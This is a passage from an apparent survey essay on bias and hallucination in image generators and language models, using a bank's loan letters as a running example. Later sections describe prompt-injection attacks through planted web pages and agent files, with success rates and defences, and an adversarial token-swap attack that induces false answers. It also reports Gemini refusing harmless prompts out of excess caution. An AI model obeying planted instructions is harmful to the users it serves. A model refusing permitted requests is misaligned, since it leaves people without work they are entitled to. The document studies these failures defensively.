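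Labelling errors distort results more when they follow the stereotype being studied. If a classifier mislabelled a fifth of the women in suits as men, the bank would count about 14 female loan officers instead of 18. Seshadri and colleagues labelled gender with CLIP, a model that links images to text. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the two models could share an association between a job and a gender. The researchers kept only pictures that CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence, which removes doubtful labels but also people whose appearance is ambiguous.

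Software can measure skin colour from an image's pixels, but lighting and make-up affect the result. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) corrected for lighting, masked out the eyes, lips and eyebrows, and measured the rest of the face. The women's skin still measured darker than the men's, perhaps partly because the generators had often given the women blusher.

Workforce statistics are also an uncertain reference, because the share of women depends on which occupations are grouped together. Gupta and Brown used 46% as the share of women among cleaners, which averages janitors (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Their 48% for scientists covers both physicists (about 20%) and psychologists (about 75%). Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners and 1% to 18% of the scientists that the generators drew, below even the lower figure for each job.

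### From early Stable Diffusion to Flux

Researchers found stereotypes in image generators soon after the public began using them. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion produced stereotypes from ordinary prompts about traits, jobs and objects, whether or not the prompt mentioned a group. OpenAI's DALL-E was also substantially biased, often in less straightforward ways, despite the company's guardrails. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) cites an early comparison in which Stable Diffusion was more likely than minDALL-E, another image generator, to favour one gender or skin tone. Other researchers found that Stable Diffusion associated some groups with poverty and malnourishment.

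In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a newer model, Flux. They generated over 16,000 pictures on 160 topics, collected 8,000 from Google Images using the same prompts, and had people label them.

| Prompts | Share of pictures showing | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income jobs | White people | 70% | 96% |
| Low-income jobs | White people | 43% | 88% |
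| High-income jobs | Men | 94% | 98% |
| Low-income jobs | Men | 85% | 80% |
| Pleasant or prosperous places | Western settings | 99% | 99% |

The racial gap between images of well-paid and badly paid jobs shrank from 27 points to 8 only because Flux drew nearly everyone as white. Flux would have seemed fairer on a test that measured only this gap. For the word "terrorist", 98% of the people Stable Diffusion drew looked Middle Eastern. The paper's text gives a figure above 90% for Flux too, but its table gives 67%.

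Google Images was more varied. About 62% of its images of pleasant places were Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern. It also had much less racial bias than the generators, though it still showed mostly men for negative traits and actions. A search engine has its own biases, so these results are not a standard of fairness, but they show that the web contains more variety than the two generators produced.

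### Whether newer generators are fairer

Gupta and Brown tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 jobs, half of them historically male and half historically female. They generated 100 pictures per job with each model, 8,000 in all.

| Model | Men in the pictures | Average distance from an equal split | Women, compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points too few |
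| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 too few |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 too few |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 too few |

Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model, shows less gender bias than the oldest when judged against the actual workforce, but not when judged against an equal split between men and women. In historically female jobs, men made up 45% of its pictures, compared with 65.5% of SDXL's. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models.

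Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, which may have hurt SDXL's results because it normally works at 1,024 by 1,024. SDXL also did worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5 when Vice, Akhtar and colleagues ran it at full size for *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025). But their survey tested how models draw objects, not which gender they give a doctor. They asked 103 models, released between August 2022 and December 2024, for pictures of 100 random objects, and checked whether each model omitted the object, added things nobody had asked for, or kept adding the same few things. A tree behind a requested apple, for example, counts against a model.

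By this measure, general-purpose models improved over the period, while models that hobbyists and others tuned for art or anime got worse. Much of that decline is deliberate, since someone who tunes a model to draw one cartoon character wants that character to appear. The improvement in general-purpose models is weak evidence that they also depict people more fairly.

Balestrio's study is the most informative on commercial generators. It covers the versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available on 28 January 2026. Balestrio used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable, and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. The table gives the share that DeepFace labelled as men.

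| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 70.6% of the people in images from OpenAI's model were men, and 93.7% of those from Google's were women. Pooling the two would give 61.5% women, a seemingly mild skew that would hide the larger, opposite skews of the two models. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from each model as white. Most of the people looked like young adults, with average apparent ages of 32 for OpenAI's model and 27 for Google's.

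The benchmark from Jaiswal and colleagues gives a different impression of Google's model. The benchmark's 13 measures cover variety and missing objects as well as each group's share of the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash divided its pictures evenly among four ethnic groups when asked for a magazine cover with the most beautiful person in the world, while 74% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures showed white people. Google may have corrected its model for prompts on which people expect bias and overlooked the prompt "a person". But Jaiswal and colleagues generated only 15 pictures per prompt with Gemini and labelled them by a different method, so the contrast could be partly an artefact.

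Gemini's result for surgeons comes from the same small sample. All 15 were women, which is compatible with a true share of men as high as 18%. Koala Lightning, a small open model, made 91% of its surgeons men. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the best bias score in the whole benchmark on this prompt, largely because of the surgeons' masks.

Newer generators, such as Google's Nano Banana 2, may behave differently from all of these, but the results so far give no reason to assume that a new version is fairer than the one it replaces.

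### Where the skew comes from

The most obvious source of bias is the training pictures. If few of them show female engineers, the model is unlikely to draw any. Captions matter too, because they determine which words a model connects with which pictures. In *Exclusive Flux*, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues tested Fluxmania V, a customised version of Flux, with 160 pictures per prompt. Asked for a romantic couple, it drew a man and a woman 97% of the time. It still did so 82.5% of the time when the prompt said "same-sex couple", but only 17.5% of the time for "gay couple". So the model could draw two men together, but had not learned to connect the term "same-sex" with such pictures.

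The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers before image generation starts, can add its own associations. Outsiders cannot trace CLIP's associations because OpenAI has not published the encoder's training data. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) examines where gender bias arises in the model by comparing what happens in each component for triplets of prompts that differ only in their gender words.

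Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the pull of the prompt, could also enlarge a skew. Suppose half of the people a model draws without a prompt are women, but only a quarter of those it draws for "an engineer". The prompt has cut the odds of a woman to a third. In an idealised model, guidance of strength $\omega$ applies this factor $\omega$ times, which gives

$$\text{share of women} = \frac{1}{1+3^{\omega}}$$

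At $\omega = 1$ the share is 25%, and at $\omega = 2$ it is 10%. Real generators follow this rule only loosely. At 7.5, the setting Gupta and Brown used, the rule would give one woman in about 3,800 pictures, whereas they found three or four female engineers in every 100. The calculation explains why stronger guidance could produce more uniform people, but it predicts the size of the effect poorly.

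Fine-tuning can add more skew, as it did in the art and anime models. A model tuned on a few hundred pictures of one kind of face will produce that kind of face more often, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

### How much of the amplification is real

Seshadri and colleagues investigated why Stable Diffusion seemed to enlarge the gender skew in its training data, when a model that learns to imitate its data should only reproduce it. They generated pictures for 62 jobs and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the same job. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an equal split between men and women. For engineers, the share of women fell from 25% in the training pictures to 10% in the generated ones.

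An image generator can seem to amplify a bias in its training data when it has only reproduced it, because captions differ from prompts. People writing captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose the data contain 20 pictures of female mechanics and 80 of male ones. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men would have captions that don't mention gender, so women would make up only 10% of that group. The prompt "a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either. A model that draws 10% women in response has reproduced the share in captions of that kind, although women make up 20% of all the pictures.

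Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts:

| Training captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All that name the job | 12.57 points |
| Those that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar that also do not mention gender | 4.35 |

When they used the training captions as prompts, only 0.68 points remained. Many of those captions include the gender, which makes the task easy, but the figure was only 2.05 points for captions that don't. This suggests that guidance and the text encoder add little to the skew when the prompt resembles the training text.

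The argument convincingly explains the cause but doesn't excuse the result, because someone who types "an engineer" still gets 10% women, and users rarely write prompts like training captions. It is useful in practice because it suggests a different remedy. Adding more pictures of female mechanics would achieve less than expected if their captions all said "female mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

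### Prompts, steering and fine-tuning

Developers who can't retrain a model from scratch have three main ways to change the mix of people it draws. The easiest is to rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. If the bank's generator draws 18% women and the bank wants 50%, software could add the word "female" to 39% of the prompts, chosen at random. Of every 100 pictures, those 39 would then show women, and so would about 11 of the other 61. This assumes that the added word always works, but the couples drawn by Fluxmania V show that it may not. Stanford HAI also found that stereotypes persisted despite attempts to reduce them.

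Steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the sampling. At each step, the software can add a push towards a chosen trait:

$$s_{\text{steered}} = s_{\text{guided}} + \lambda\,\big[\,s_\theta(x_t,t,\text{“a woman”}) - s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push, and the software again decides at random which pictures receive it. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations and an extra run of the network at each step. A push that is too strong could also change the clothes or setting along with the gender. Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method, steers outputs towards a chosen mix. Balestrio notes that such techniques can shift the visible proportions, but typically do not examine how the model represents a generic human.

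Fine-tuning towards a target mix changes the model itself. Engineers continue training it on pictures chosen to match the target, or penalise it when a batch of its pictures departs from the target. Generating a picture then takes no more computation than before. But engineers have to choose a target for every trait they want to correct, and a correction for one job may not carry over to another. Progress can be uneven across jobs, whatever the cause. In Stable Diffusion 3, pictures of teachers and social workers became more balanced, while pictures of pilots became less balanced.

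All three methods need some way to recognise the prompts for which the target mix is wrong.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Raghavan (2024) explains in the company's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

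The feature also applied this range to prompts about history. On 21 February, social media users began to point out that it depicted the US Founding Fathers as people of colour (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). Other images showed a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era (MPR News, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'*, 2024). One prompt recorded in the AI Incident Database was only for an illustration of a 1943 German soldier. The tool also often did not fulfil requests for pictures of white people.

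Elon Musk and other critics called Google "woke", and some people concluded that it was deliberately discriminating against white people. According to the AI Incident Database, The Verge objected instead that some of the pictures in effect erased the history of discrimination. A picture of a Black Founding Father, for example, suggests that Black Americans had a share of political power that the real founders denied them.

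Google stopped generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Raghavan gave two causes: the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. The following week Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the responses had "shown bias". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* published the memo. Futurism's *Has Google really done its homework?* reports that the corrections took months.

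Raghavan's account supports the view that Google tried to solve a real problem but applied the solution too widely. Varying people's ethnicity suits a prompt for football players, but not one for the Founding Fathers, whose ethnicity is known. "A white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, specifies ethnicity, and a model that refuses it has failed to follow a harmless instruction. A rule that handled these cases could still work poorly for "a nineteenth-century surgeon", since nearly all, but not all, such surgeons were men.

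### Supplying the facts first

Other image generators had the same problem as Google's. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, assembled 756 cases, each pairing a group of people in a historical event with a record of which races or genders took part. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group, with and without an added instruction to show diversity. A classifier then labelled every face.

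They also tested a fix in which a language model uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia to infer who took part in the event, then adds this information to the prompt before DALL-E 3 generates the image. The table shows the results for race with one of the two diversity instructions they tried. The first column of figures gives the share of the classifier's seven racial categories that a picture correctly included or left out.

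| Prompt to DALL-E 3 | Categories correct | Average excess of racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| With the instruction and retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instruction made the pictures less accurate, but the retrieved facts more than offset the loss. The absolute figures are less reliable than the differences, because a single mislabelled face can add a racial group to a picture. The historical record, which GPT-4o compiled from Wikipedia, also has errors. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

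The repair requires a search and a call to a language model for every picture. It also depends on a record of who was present, which the sources often lack for ordinary people in the past. Because every case in the test is historical, the results can't show whether a system with this repair would still draw a varied set of doctors when the prompt leaves the choice open.

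## Why remedies for classifiers do not carry over unchanged

The bank can repair its loan classifier with standard methods, such as collecting more labelled data, moving the threshold or adding a reject option. The argument that these methods will not repair the LLM that writes the letters, at least not without changes, has four premises:

1. The LLM's outputs are open-ended, so no labelled test set covers them and somebody has to judge whether each one is wrong.
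2. The LLM has no ready-made reject option, because its probabilities measure confidence in words and not in claims.
3. An injected instruction is not a small change to an input. It is meaningful text, and whether the model should follow it depends on who wrote it.
4. Bias can lie in the mix of many outputs, and the right mix depends on the context, so there is no threshold to move.

Engineers have rebuilt part of the old remedy in each case, but only by adding something that the loan classifier never needed.

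### Judging open-ended answers

After a few years the bank knows whether each borrower repaid, so it can count the classifier's errors. It has no such record for a generated letter. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to measure the error of a predicted number, ranking or probability distribution, but gives no standard measure for free-form text. Someone first has to define what the text means for the task and how serious each mistake is. The bank also learns less from labels on letters. It can learn something about every similar applicant from a loan marked "defaulted", but a letter marked "wrong" may be wrong because of one clause that the next letter won't contain.

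A second model can turn much of this back into classification. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, a judge model labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark leaves out the abstentions and scores detectors on the other two labels. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise treats whether a document supports a response as a binary classification. If the bank built such a verifier for its letters, the classifier remedies would apply to the verifier. The bank could label more letters, or lower the score at which the verifier flags a letter.

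Suppose 20 of every 1,000 letters contain an invented reason, and the verifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the sound letters. Staff would review 67 letters, 18 of them bad, and only two bad letters would reach customers.

This works only if the verifier is as accurate on real letters as it was in testing. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that check citations, suggests it may not be. GPT-5.1 caught every fake reference built from templates to evade detection, but only 66% of the 90 written by language models. It also rejected 10 of the 23 valid references grouped with those 90. These samples are small, but GPT-5.1 did worst on the errors most like those a verifier would have to catch in use.

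A verifier can also lack the same facts as the model it checks. In *Delulu* (2026), a test of invented code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% on undefined variables, which a reader can spot from the code itself, but 83% on imports, where it had to know which software packages exist. Newer models probably do better, but they will still need the loan file to check a letter about a loan. A bank that rents a closed model also has fewer verifiers to choose from, because some detectors use the generator's internal activity, which the bank cannot see. According to *Mycelium* (2026), this activity may reveal failures that the text alone does not.

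### Confidence in a claim

The loan classifier's reject option needs one score per applicant. An LLM assigns a probability to every token, but these do not combine into a useful score for a whole letter. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the letter would have a probability of $0.9^{200}$, less than one in a billion. A cut-off on that number would reject nearly every long letter, including sound ones.

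A language model can spread its probability over many wordings of one claim, so a single sentence can have a low probability even when the model is confident in the claim. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. A model can also learn to abstain, and the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose reproduces the rule behind the reject option. These methods give language models a reject option for short questions with one answer, but they require extra training or several answers per question.

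A letter is harder because the system has to decide what to reject. Withholding the whole letter over one doubtful reason wastes the rest of it, but deleting the reason may leave a letter that explains nothing. The system therefore has to split the letter into claims, estimate its confidence in each, and check that the remaining text still serves the letter's purpose.

### Instructions and small changes

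Researchers often define a classifier $f$ as robust around an input $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The requirement is that no change to the input smaller than $\epsilon$ alters the label. This is sensible if such a change should never alter the right answer, as when an attacker adjusts a few pixels in an image of a stop sign.

With text, however, adding the single word "not" to a covering note can reverse what the bank's letter should say, while an injected instruction may be a paragraph long. If the bank proved that its LLM ignores every change of up to three words, it would still not know how the LLM responds to a planted paragraph, and the LLM would misread notes whose meaning depends on a word like "not". Nor can any measure of distance between texts show who wrote them.

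Adversarial training, together with detectors, has greatly lowered the success rates of attacks on leading models. The procedure carries over from classifiers, but each training example now has to show where the text came from, because the correct response to the same sentence depends on its source. A detector is itself a classifier, whose threshold the bank can adjust in the usual way.

Some defences for classifiers guarantee that no change to the input within a set distance will alter the output. That guarantee does not carry over. Most defences for classifiers never had a proof either, as NIST pointed out, which makes the loss less serious. The nearest replacement is a design such as CaMeL, which guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the agent's program, whatever the text's length or wording.

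### A mix of outputs without a threshold

The bank can set a separate threshold for each group only if it knows every past applicant's score, group and true outcome. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the established fairness measures require class labels, which most generated text does not have.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six leading models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents. No single character is an error, because the researchers didn't ask for a real person. Whether the results as a whole are biased depends on the standard used, as with the stories about nurses.

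Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a target must justify it. For a general request they prefer the resident population, because they take the character to represent the public of the place named in the prompt. They would use workforce figures only where the aim is to reproduce the workforce. They acknowledge that this preference is also open to dispute, and the choice of target has a large effect on the result. When they replaced the population's shares for race, religion and sexual orientation with equal shares for every category, the measured gap for the same stories changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

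### The argument that fair language models are impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can guarantee the common fairness criteria for a general-purpose LLM, even with much better measurements.

One fairness criterion is that a model should not be given information about a person's group. A lender can delete the gender column from its data, but such information appears throughout text, and removing it damages the text. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" also removes the hint that she went to Brazil.

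Whether a model meets a criterion that compares groups, such as equalised odds, depends on the population it is applied to. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair on every possible population. A loan classifier serves one bank's applicants, whereas a general-purpose LLM has no identifiable population. Sensitive information is also relevant to some of an LLM's uses and not to others. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing all sensitive information would leave the model of little use.

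A system can also be unfair even when each of its components is fair. Suppose two screening models each pass half of group 0 and half of group 1, and an applicant must pass both. If the models pass the same people in group 0 but choose independently in group 1, half of group 0 gets through but only a quarter of group 1 does.

Finally, a search engine can be fair to websites by giving them comparable exposure, but an LLM may use their content to answer a question without exposing users to any of the sites.

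These points support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that a new framework might get around it. The proof about populations also applies to classifiers, since a loan model that is fair in one city may be unfair in another. In practice, classifiers differ because each usually has only one use. A bank can also restrict an LLM to one use and test it there, as Anthis and colleagues recommend. *LangFair* (2025) describes software for such testing, which computes fairness measures from the user's own prompts.

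*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) measures, separately for each group, how closely a model's outputs resemble real examples and how much of the real variety they cover. Okanović and colleagues define a fair generation task, which they consider much more complex than fair prediction because the model generates several attributes that affect one another. Parziale and Palomba (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, propose LLM agents that check each response for unfairness and revise it before the user sees it. All eight configurations in their preliminary test produced compliant responses, but checking responses one at a time would miss a skew that appears only across hundreds of them.

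### When the language model is the classifier

If a bank asks an LLM to sort applicants into "approve" and "refuse", the LLM is a classifier, and fairness criteria such as equalised odds apply directly. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) shows that the remedies for classifiers can apply too, even to a closed model such as GPT-4o.

One of their tasks is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

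1. They put the question to the LLM as multiple choice and record the probability it gives to each option.
2. They ask it to guess the person's race, once on the assumption that the person earns more than $50,000 and once on the assumption that the person doesn't.
3. They use these few numbers as the features for a small classifier, which they train on labelled examples with an existing fairness method.

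The method leaves the LLM unchanged. On another income dataset, with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, it did better than training a fair classifier on the original data or on an LLM's internal representations. With more examples, the other approaches did better. The method still needs labelled cases that record both the outcome and the group, which a bank has for loans but not for letters.

Anthis and colleagues accept that people can use LLMs as classifiers, but reply that this is not the main use. That matters for a claim about general-purpose models, but makes no difference to a bank that uses one to sort applicants.

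### If the cause is shared, why not the remedy?

The strongest objection to this argument comes from Kalai and colleagues' research on why models hallucinate. They write that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", which might suggest that engineers could fix them by improving the classification.

A remedy that works for classifiers may not work for generative models, even where their errors share a cause. The theorem sets a lower bound on the rate at which a model generates errors, based on how poorly the model checks statements. Making the model a better checker lowers that bound, but does not necessarily lower the error rate.

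Consider again the 1,000 people with 1,000 true birthdays and 364,000 false ones. Suppose a model spreads half of its probability evenly over the true birthdays, 0.0005 each, and the other half evenly over the false ones, about 0.0000014 each. The cut-off of 1 in 364,000, about 0.0000027, lies between these two values, so using it to separate true from false classifies every birthday correctly. Yet half of the birthdays the model generates are false.

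Pretraining would tend to move a model out of this state, because a model in it is badly calibrated. But the example shows that getting better at telling true statements from false ones does not by itself stop a model from producing false ones. This model's probabilities already separate every true birthday from every false one, and it errs only because the software samples without using the cut-off. A filter that discarded statements below the cut-off would remove all the errors. A classifier needs no such filter, because its judgement is already its output.

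Generation also aims for variety. This is one way prediction and generation "have different desiderata", as Kalai and Vempala put it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that people want a language model to produce a wide range of valid outputs. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range. A developer can therefore reduce errors by narrowing what the model writes, but the loss of variety is itself a fault, and one that a two-label classifier cannot have.

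Some remedies do carry over. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift and false training data among the sources of error in both kinds of model, and better data helps with both.

### Hallucinations as adversarial examples

An earlier paper, *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023), linked hallucination to a different classifier failure, arguing that hallucinations are another form of adversarial example. Their software repeatedly swapped tokens in an ordinary question for others that made a chosen false answer more probable. After a few swaps, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, dated the start of the Second World War to 2022.

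The attack produced the chosen falsehood for 92% of questions with Vicuna-7B and 54% with Llama 2 7B. Starting from random tokens instead of a question, it succeeded 81% and 31% of the time, respectively. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 26 questions.

These results show that an attacker can induce a hallucination, but they do not explain hallucinations that occur without an attacker, such as the wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Yao and colleagues also prove that some change to the input can make part of a transformer produce any output. However, their proof puts no limit on the size of the change, and it replaces the representation of every input token with that of the desired one. Adversarial examples are surprising because the change is small. Adversarial training might make this attack harder, but it would not teach a model a birthday it had never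 learned.

### What becomes of each remedy

| Remedy for a classifier | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails | Nearest counterpart for a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled data | Each case has one right label | Many different letters can be right, and a letter can be partly wrong | Examples of good responses, and labelled claims to train a verifier |
| Moving the threshold | One score separates the labels | A letter has no single score, and a skewed mix of stories has no score at all | A confidence target for claims, or steering towards a target mix |
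| Recalibration | The score estimates the chance that the label is right | Token probabilities also depend on wording | Confidence estimated from the meanings of several answers |
| Reject option | The system can set aside a whole case | A letter mixes sound and doubtful claims | Abstaining, or removing unsupported claims |
| Adversarial training | A small change should not alter the right answer | The right response to an instruction depends on who wrote it | Training on conflicts between sources, with detectors and limits on what an agent can do |
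| Fairness constraint | Groups, decisions and, for some criteria, true outcomes are on record | An invented character has no true outcome, and the right mix depends on the use | A justified target mix, matched prompts, or removal of chosen causal effects |

### The loan example

If the bank used one LLM both to decide on loans and to give the reasons, it could miss bias by testing only the decisions, as Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They made a second version of each, keeping the finances the same but replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income. Four small open models approved or denied each version and chose reasons for denial from a standard list of nine.

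Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions noticeably more often. The fourth, Mistral-7B, had an average gap in denial rates of only 0.6 percentage points. But when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave 3.47 reasons on average, against 2.56 for the matched versions, and in 51.3% of cases, against 7.7%, it cited "Other", which an applicant can do little to correct or dispute. A bank that equalised Mistral's denial rates would have changed almost no decisions, and the difference in reasons would have remained.

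The models lacked the applicants' credit scores and received prompts in a format they had not been trained on, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to what a bank would find with a leading model. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, decisions about credit, jobs, medical care and legal risk and asked them only to explain those decisions. The main results count differences in either direction, which any two differently worded texts would produce.

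The average differences in one direction are more informative. Explanations for racial minorities were about 2 words shorter than those for White people, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. Four of 25 such comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

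The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, but evidence on whether it works is mixed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) told an LLM to "use no bias" when recommending mortgage decisions. This eliminated the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, telling Llama 3.1 8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its gap in denials from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling Qwen2.5-7B to be fair and unbiased raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8. Across 60 combinations of model, state and group, the second instruction also raised the number in which "Other" was significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods from 20 to 35. Bowen and colleagues' prompt stated the applicant's race, which may be easier for a model to disregard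 than a neighbourhood.

Most of these problems are easier to handle in the bank's original arrangement, where a classifier decides and an LLM writes the letter. The bank learns who repaid, so it can use the ordinary remedies to correct the decisions. If it also derives the reasons from the classifier and uses the LLM only to put them into words, a verifier need only check that the letter gives that decision and those reasons, and the bank can label examples for this check. An instruction planted in the covering note cannot change the decision, and the verifier should catch a letter that states the wrong one.

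Unlike a story about a CEO, the bank's task also has a fairness target. Two files that differ only in the name should lead to the same reasons, and matched prompts can test whether they do.

A letter can give the right decision for the right reasons and still be curt, so the bank would also have to decide how large a difference in tone between groups it will accept.

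## How the three failures affect one another, and whether they are dominant

When Google tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more varied, the model produced historically inaccurate pictures, so a fix for bias caused hallucination. Other fixes also have side effects, though researchers have measured only some of them.

### Retrieval and planted text

Searching the web makes the bank's LLM less likely to invent a mortgage rule but exposes it to planted instructions. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), a paper on attacks against retrieval systems, claims both effects but does not measure the trade-off.

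A planted page can do nothing until the search returns it, so the risk is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{page retrieved}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{page retrieved})$$

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured the first in *SearchInject*. With a standard keyword search, the planted page reached the top ten results in 94% of 1,200 tests. Adding a filter that scores each page on its relevance, signs of search manipulation and text that looks like instructions cut the figure to 16%. Two other search methods gave similar results. The researchers constructed the pages themselves, so the 94% figure does not measure how often this happens on the real web.

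They learned much less about the second probability. In 104 follow-up cases, they could not confirm that the model had obeyed a planted page even without the filter, so they could not tell whether the filter prevents successful attacks. A sixfold drop in exposure would cut successful attacks sixfold only if the pages that still get through are no more persuasive than the blocked ones. They may well be more persuasive, since the filter removes the pages that look most like instructions.

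Retrieval also changes the errors that remain. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested retrieval on two sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia. Hallucinations fell overall, but many questions that the model had got wrong under every wording now came out right or wrong depending on the wording, because rewording a question made the software fetch different passages. If customers with different first languages tend to phrase a question differently, they could get different facts, which would be a form of bias, though the paper does not test for this.

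### Stronger instruction-following

An injection works because the model follows instructions, so a model that follows them better should be easier to hijack. Comparisons within model families give this some support. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) tested three Llama models without defensive training, and the one best at following instructions had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results by relevance. Larger Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to hijack than smaller ones, but the pattern was much less regular among Qwen3 models.

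The link disappears in comparisons across developers. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted instructions in the files, terminal output and other material that agents read while doing 40 computing tasks. The attack success rate averaged 19.6% across 19 models and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The correlation between this rate and scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning was −0.28, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack. Among the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31, which could be due to chance. Capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success in either study (the square of the correlation).

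Training probably explains most of the rest. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that defensive training made attacks less successful against all three of the Llama models it tested. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, notes that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates.

Following instructions well can also help the defender. On a set of cases where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding defensive instructions to the prompt. Separate safety classifiers designed for chat left the rate at about 44%. The defensive instructions made some models worse at their tasks, by varying amounts.

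More reasoning also tends to help, according to *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). *CAVEAT* (2026) found the same in online shops designed to steer an agent towards purchases that suit the seller. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product for the user 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. The shops steered the agent rather than planting commands, so this is only indirect evidence about injection.

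### Lost variety and invented packages

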